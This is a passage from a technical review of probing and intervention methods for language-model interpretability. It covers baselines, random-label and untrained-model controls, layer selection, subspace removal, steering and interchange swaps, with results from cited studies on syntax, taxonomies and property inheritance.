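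Less of the advantage remained with the structural probe, which was scored by rank correlation. The best simple baseline here was a "majority tree", which joins the positions most often linked in training sentences of the same length and ignores the words. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by joining each word to the next.

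The result shows that a score on ordinary text mixes syntax with meaning, but Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The drop may come from the probe, which could learn to use meaning from the ordinary sentences it was trained on. A fair test would also train the probe on nonsense, but they did not have enough invented words to do that. Invented words are also unusual input for the model, which may process them less well for reasons unrelated to grammar.

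The majority tree is a strong baseline because some of the 125 trees that five words can form are far more common in English than others, and a probe can learn which ones. A probe's score should therefore be compared with the best guess based on word position, not with a random tree.

H-probes, a study of reasoning, uses a control similar to nonsense words by numbering nodes at random. The node names then carry no meaning, and only position and copying remain as surface cues. An equivalent test for taxonomies would define invented concepts in the prompt and check whether the fitted map places them correctly.

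### Frequency, position and spelling

A simpler baseline is to fit the same probe to the suspected cue alone. For a taxonomy, the most obvious cue is the name. Countries appear in text more often than most of their cities, and their names differ in length and form. One can predict depth from a name's frequency and token count, and compare the result with the probe's. Li and Subramani found that common word forms were easier to classify than rare ones, especially by dictionary form, so frequency can also affect accuracy within a level.

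A baseline map fitted to static embeddings tests for a broader set of cues. These vectors don't depend on context, and include Skip-gram vectors and the model's own vectors before its first layer. If the baseline assigns "Eastern Asia" to "Asia" as reliably as LHE does, the middle layers have added nothing to that step. This baseline is especially important for organizations, LHE's best domain, because many intermediate names there end in "company", the name of the parent.

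Diego-Simón and colleagues used raw activations as another baseline for their trained grammar probes. In nested clauses, the innermost subject and verb are next to each other, and the raw activations did as well on that pair as either probe. A correct edge there is therefore no evidence that a probe has found more than the raw activations already show.

When position might explain a probe's fit, as it might for paths written out by a model, control labels can be assigned by position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels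 among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels.

That study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Scores on the real labels exceeded scores on the shuffled labels for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detect something beyond position.

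One could apply the same shuffle to H-probes by exchanging the depths of nodes at the same position in paths of the same length. In a seven-node tree, however, every direct path between leaves on opposite sides has the depths 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the shuffle would leave these depths unchanged. Such paths can't distinguish depth from position, so the test would need other paths or less regular trees.

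### The same fit on an untrained model

An untrained network can make structure easy to extract because its layers mix information from neighbouring words, which a probe can exploit. Fitting the probe to a network with random weights measures this effect. Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The table shows their results for a linear part-of-speech probe.

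| Activations | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is hardly more accurate with ELMo's second layer than with the untrained layer. But its accuracy on random labels is 10 points lower with the second layer, which suggests that the word's identity is less accessible there and that the probe relies more on something the layer has computed. Using both controls is therefore more informative than using either alone. Training makes a clearer difference when the probe has to find each word's head. The bilinear probe found about 80 percent of heads with the untrained layer and about 90 percent with ELMo's first layer.

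An "untrained" baseline can either keep the trained word vectors or randomise every weight, and a study should specify which it uses. The baseline used here, like Hewitt and Manning's, keeps the word vectors, so it isolates what the later layers learned. Randomising every weight would also remove the trained word vectors and give a lower baseline.

An untrained model can't answer the questions that filter the LHE data, so a control with one would have to reuse the pairs that the trained model answered correctly. Any accuracy above chance would then come from the names or the method. For H-probes, the control could feed the correct paths to an untrained network. Random weights still mix each token with the ones before it, so if a distance probe did well there, mixing between neighbours could explain the fit without a representation of the tree.

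### Choosing layers and prompts on the test data

A search over many settings can produce a good score by luck. Suppose that 40 layers all have a true accuracy of 60 percent and that we measure each on 100 examples. The typical error of one measurement is 4.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 71 percent on average. The real inflation is smaller because all layers are tested on the same examples, which usually makes the errors of neighbouring layers similar. We should still expect the best score to be above 60 percent, even though no layer is better than another.

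Choosing a layer by its test score can inflate the reported result. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting the score on another, as Maudslay and Cotterell did with a development set. Dawes and colleagues chose their layers by test score, and Sakata and colleagues describe no separate data for their search over layers and ranks. Sakata and colleagues already divide the trees by continent, so they could choose the layer and rank with Oceania held out and keep Asia and Africa for the final test.

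The choice of prompt can also affect results, sometimes more than the choice of layer. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice prompts with plain ones in Llama 3.1 8B, LHE's accuracy changed by at most 7 percentage points in any domain, but its steering success rose by 16 to 30 points. The simplest alternative method, steering with the average of a parent's children, sometimes improved even more. For persons, its success rose from 10 to 70 percent, while LHE's rose from 64 to 92. With plain prompts in Qwen3 14B, the average steered better than LHE on locations, succeeding 79 percent of the time compared with 71. Comparing methods under a single prompt could therefore be misleading about how much they differ.

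### Which studies ran which controls

The table covers the four main lines of work on linear fits to hierarchies and lists other researchers who later ran controls.

| Control | Structural probes | Park and colleagues | LHE | H-probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled labels | By Hewitt and Liang, on related probes | Yes, vectors shuffled among tokens | None reported | Yes, shuffled nodes |
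| Test on new data | New sentences, mostly familiar words | New words of the same concept | New branches | New examples and larger trees |
| Names without meaning | By Maudslay and Cotterell | Not applicable to a fixed vocabulary | None reported | Yes, random node numbers |
| Surface cues alone | Yes, word order and static vectors | Vectors are already static | None reported | None reported for position |
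| Untrained model | Yes, one untrained layer | By Golechha and colleagues | None reported | None reported |
| Settings chosen on separate data | By Maudslay and Cotterell | No layer to choose | None described | No |

Grammar probes have been tested most thoroughly, partly because they have been studied the longest. LHE has the strictest train-test split but lacks baselines that would separate the model's knowledge from information in the names themselves. H-probes have little capacity to memorise, and the main control they lack is for position. Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors are a strong control for the word lists, but it was other researchers who objected that random concepts can also produce right angles.

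In a new study, splitting the data should come first, because no later test can repair a leak between the training and test sets. The probe's settings can then be chosen within the training branches. Baselines from spelling, frequency, position and static vectors take very little computation, and if one matches the probe, there is no reason to go further. Random labels come next, assigned to whatever unit the probe might memorise, such as the word in a sentence, the country in a taxonomy or the position in a path. Fitting the probe to an untrained model takes more computation, because every activation has to be collected again. Comparisons between fitted maps need their own baseline from random subspaces and unrelated relations. Interventions on the model take the most work and are the hardest to interpret, so they are best saved for fits that have passed the other tests.

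## How can one test whether the model uses the structure?

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the model's activations and observing the output. They can remove a subspace, add a concept vector, or swap the content of a subspace between two inputs.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace. Then UUᵀh is the part of an activation h that lies in the subspace, and the operations are

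```
removal     h − UUᵀh
steering    h + v
swapping    h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)
```

where v is the added vector and h′ is the activation from the other input.

Suppose activations have two numbers, with Japan at (2, 1) and Turkey at (5, 5), and a probe separates Eastern from Western Asia along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Japan's coordinate along u is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, and Turkey's is 7. Removing this direction subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from Japan and 7u = (4.2, 5.6) from Turkey. Both end up at (0.8, −0.6), so later layers cannot use this activation to distinguish the two countries. Replacing Japan's original coordinate with Turkey's adds 5u = (3, 4) to Japan and gives (5, 5), which is Turkey's activation because the two differ only along u. In a real model they would also differ in other directions, and the swap would not change those differences.

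Setting the coordinate to zero can move activations far from their original positions. The point (0.8, −0.6) is 2 away from Japan and 7 away from Turkey, so later layers may receive activations unlike any they normally process, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model determines the language of its output, instead sets the coordinate to its average. With an average of 4.5, Japan and Turkey both move to (3.5, 3), halfway between their original positions. Dawes and colleagues set the coordinates to zero when they ablated H-probe subspaces, so some of the damage they found may come from giving later layers unusual activations.

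Removing the subspace tests whether the model depends on any information in it. That information may not be the hierarchy, since the same directions can carry other information. If removal has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Steering tests whether a direction can change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because later layers may respond to changes along it even if activations hardly vary along it in ordinary text. Steering also doesn't establish that the representation is linear. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering needs only places in the network where adding a vector has predictable effects.

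Replacing a subspace's activations with those from another input can test whether the subspace carries a particular variable. If it does, the model should produce the output expected when that variable takes its value from the other input. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the output matches this prediction.

### Matched comparisons

Removing any part of an activation can impair the model, so a test should compare the effect of removing the fitted subspace with that of removing random subspaces of the same rank and, as the H-probe ablations showed, the same variance.

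The size of a change in a model's scores is a poor guide to how much information the model has lost. When Dawes and colleagues removed the entire activation, accuracy fell to zero. Removing only the H-probe subspace did not reduce accuracy to zero, yet it changed the model's scores for the next node more.

*Steering the Language Axis* uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector as a control. These are nearly perpendicular to the language direction, so they show the effect of any change of that size. But later layers may hardly respond to random directions, so a stricter control in a taxonomy would be the difference between two real concept vectors from another branch. For example, adding "part of Brazil" minus "part of Peru" to the activation for Paris should not make the model answer "Germany".

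Swapping a subspace between two examples that share the same value can serve as a control. Osaka and Kyoto are both in Japan, so swapping a "country" subspace between their activations should not change the model's answer about which country either city is in.

A good intervention also leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested this with subject-verb agreement in BERT-base. They looked for the smallest subspace from which a small network could distinguish kinds of nouns, and the smallest for forms of verbs. These had 4 and 3 dimensions, out of 768. They then hid the subject or the verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay" and removed one of the subspaces from the last layer's activation at the hidden word.

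Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Removing the verb subspace made BERT worse at choosing the verb form but hardly affected its choice of noun form, so each removal serves as a control for the other. BERT also still predicted the right part of speech. Removing the noun subspace lowered the total probability of nouns in the subject position only from 0.85 to 0.82.

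The subspaces were also partly nested. In many layers, a subspace that distinguished kinds of nouns lay inside the one for all parts of speech and had about half as many dimensions. However, the experiments removed subspaces at the last layer, so the results show only that BERT's final prediction step depends on these directions.

### Editing a sentence's tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used probes to replace one syntactic tree with another in BERT's activations. This can show how the model responds to a different tree, which removing syntactic information can't. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They changed the activations in small steps until a probe predicted the tree for one of these readings, and then ran the remaining layers.

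Edits made with distance probes shifted the predictions in the expected direction. Editing toward the tree for "were" made plural verbs more probable, most clearly when the probe was non-linear. Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect. No probe's edits had a consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions, although its activations contained enough information for the probes to fit well.

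Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found a likely reason for some of these negative results. If an activation contains two copies of the tree, a probe may learn to use one while later layers use the other. Editing through the probe then changes the copy that later layers don't use. To look for such copies, they estimated how much information BERT's activations contain about each word's depth in the tree. The first half of each activation contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like the bit), the second half 2.6, and the whole activation only 2.7, so most of the information was present in both halves.

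They then trained probes with dropout, which forces a probe to use every copy of the information about the structure. Edits through these probes had larger effects. Edits through depth probes now changed the predicted words, and the question-answering model's output changed too. Editing its activations towards the correct tree improved its answers.

Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect above 1 percentage point. But on these tests, both models always answered that the second sentence followed, so their answers were weak evidence about whether they used syntax.

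Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. Like depth and distance, verb bias can take many values. They found a low-dimensional direction for it in vectors extracted from language models, and moving the vectors to chosen values systematically shifted the models' preference between structures. The same vectors also contained error signals that could in principle help a model learn from its prompt, but these signals did not affect the output. A variable can therefore be easy to decode from a vector that affects the output without causing that effect.

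### From one parent to the whole tree

The steering test for LHE checks a single link. In one of Sakata and colleagues' successful examples, Llama 3.1 8B first placed the Indian city of Silvassa in India, and after the edit it answered "Japan". But an edit also counts as a success if "Japan" becomes more likely than "India", even if the model has become less likely to answer "Japan". For example, an edit would succeed if it lowered the probability of "India" from 0.7 to 0.0001 and that of "Japan" from 0.001 to 0.0002. LHE's success rates of 35 to 67 percent in Llama 3.1 8B use this criterion.

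Even when the new parent becomes the model's top answer, this is weak evidence that the model uses a tree. A model with an unordered list of countries could pass, and so could a vector that only makes the word "Japan" more likely. A stronger test would be to ask the model for the country, region and continent after each edit and check whether all three answers are consistent.

| Edit to "Osaka" | Country | Region | Continent |
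|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | China | Eastern Asia, as before | Asia, as before |
| Japan to Turkey | Turkey | Western Asia | Asia, as before |
| Japan to France | France | Western Europe | Europe |

An edit that affects only the country would pass the test in the first row and fail the other two, while one that disrupts everything about the location would fail the first. Comparing edits over different tree distances is therefore more informative than averaging over random pairs of countries.

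Steering between sibling categories should also be tested. For example, steering from Eastern Asia to Western Asia should make Japan and China less probable and the countries of Western Asia more probable, without favouring any one of them. Park and colleagues set the same requirement for their "animal" vector, but tested it only at the last layer.

Replacing Osaka's entire activation with Istanbul's might also make the model give all the answers expected if Osaka were in Turkey. The test therefore needs questions whose answers should stay the same, such as which letter Osaka's name starts with. If the prompt also mentions Kyoto, the model should still place it in Japan.

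A model that has a hierarchy could still fail this test. It might store Osaka's country and region separately, so editing one would leave the other unchanged. The edit could also be incomplete. In the toy vectors for the geography example, Japan is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and Turkey is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping only the two numbers for the region turns Japan into (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which combines Western Asia with Japan's own edge and matches no node in the tree. A consistent edit has to change the numbers for the country as well.

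This overlap between levels also makes swaps harder to interpret. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that interchange intervention accuracy assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activations. In a nested arrangement, the vector for Japan contains the vector for Eastern Asia, so a subspace found for "country" may also encode the region.

### Property inheritance

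In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested whether models rely on a taxonomy or just on similarity when they infer that a property of birds probably applies to robins too. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the model can't answer from memorised facts about the property.

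The data contain 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members are as similar to the category as possible, and half are as dissimilar as possible. For birds, a bee is a similar non-member and a cabinet is a dissimilar one. The study measures similarity in two ways, using people's choices of the odd one out among three objects and vectors for word senses. It covers four instruction-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

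Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the models represent "B is a kind of A". This method learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping some rotated coordinates between two prompts produces the answer that a proposed causal graph predicts. In their graph, the answer is "yes" if A has the property and B is a kind of A. Swapping the right coordinates from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should therefore change "no" to "yes".

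They trained the rotation on 3,000 prompts and tested it on the rest. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, swaps worked well in the middle layers at the last token of the second concept's name, but poorly at the first concept's name. As a control, they trained the method to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was always lower in this control, so the method's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

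The table gives results with similarity based on human choices. The hard pairs are dissimilar category members, such as penguins for birds, and similar non-members, such as bees.

| Model | Correct answers without a swap (%) | Swaps with the predicted answer, all pairs (%) | The same, hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
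| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

On the hard pairs, accuracy falls by 17 or 18 points, even though the training data included all types of pairs. With the word-sense measure, it falls by only 3 to 5 points. When the training data contained only similar members and dissimilar outsiders, so that either taxonomy or similarity gave the right answer, the learned subspaces relied more on similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' activations.

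The models' own mistakes probably explain part of the drop, because the swaps are scored against the taxonomy rather than the model's own answers. Gemma 2 9B gets 15 percent of all questions wrong. If the hard pairs made up half the data and accounted for all of these errors, the model would get 70 percent of the hard pairs right without a swap, close to the 67 percent after one. The subspace might then carry the model's answers almost perfectly, with those answers already influenced by similarity. Scoring each swap against the model's original answer to the other prompt would test this.

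The swaps also don't fully separate the relation from the answer. The first concept always has the property in these prompts, so the answer is "yes" exactly when B is a kind of A. A subspace that carried only the upcoming answer would get the same score. Prompts with two different properties could separate them. For example, if birds are daxable, it doesn't follow that robins "have feps". The models correctly answered "no" to 83 to 98 percent of such questions. Swapping the relation into one of these prompts should leave the "no" unchanged, whereas swapping the answer would change it to "yes".

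### When a swap creates its own effect

A successful swap can also be misleading because it may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is zero for every input. The table shows swaps from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

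| Direction of the swap | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as swapping the third number, which normally carries the signal. The two inputs differ in the first number, and the swap spreads this difference over the first and second numbers. The second number then takes a value it never has in ordinary use, and this changes the output.

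Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names among 3,072 hidden numbers inside layer 8. A matrix reduces these to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's log odds for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but only by 13.5 percent without the part of the direction that the matrix ignores. Swapping all 3,072 numbers slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. In the activations passed from layer to layer, a fitted direction reduced the log odds by 140.7 percent, which reverses the preference, and by 127.5 percent without the part in the corresponding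 ignored dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider interventions on these activations less likely to mislead.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations generally vary partly along directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction can contain such a part too. When they remove the ignored part from the direction of the third number in the copying network, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct direction looks misleading by this test.

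That calculation leaves the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45, but the swap formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again, the same as for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden numbers can exchange the roles of the two directions.

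Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The swap inside layer 8 switched the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log odds because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and three contributions of this size would reverse it.

Swapping the whole activation at the same place is a useful check. If swapping one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole activation doesn't, the model may not normally carry the variable there. Two parts of the activation may also carry it and cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely to be common. The same check would suit the property-inheritance experiment, where one would replace the entire activation for "orchids" with the one for "robins" at the layer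 where the fitted swap works best.
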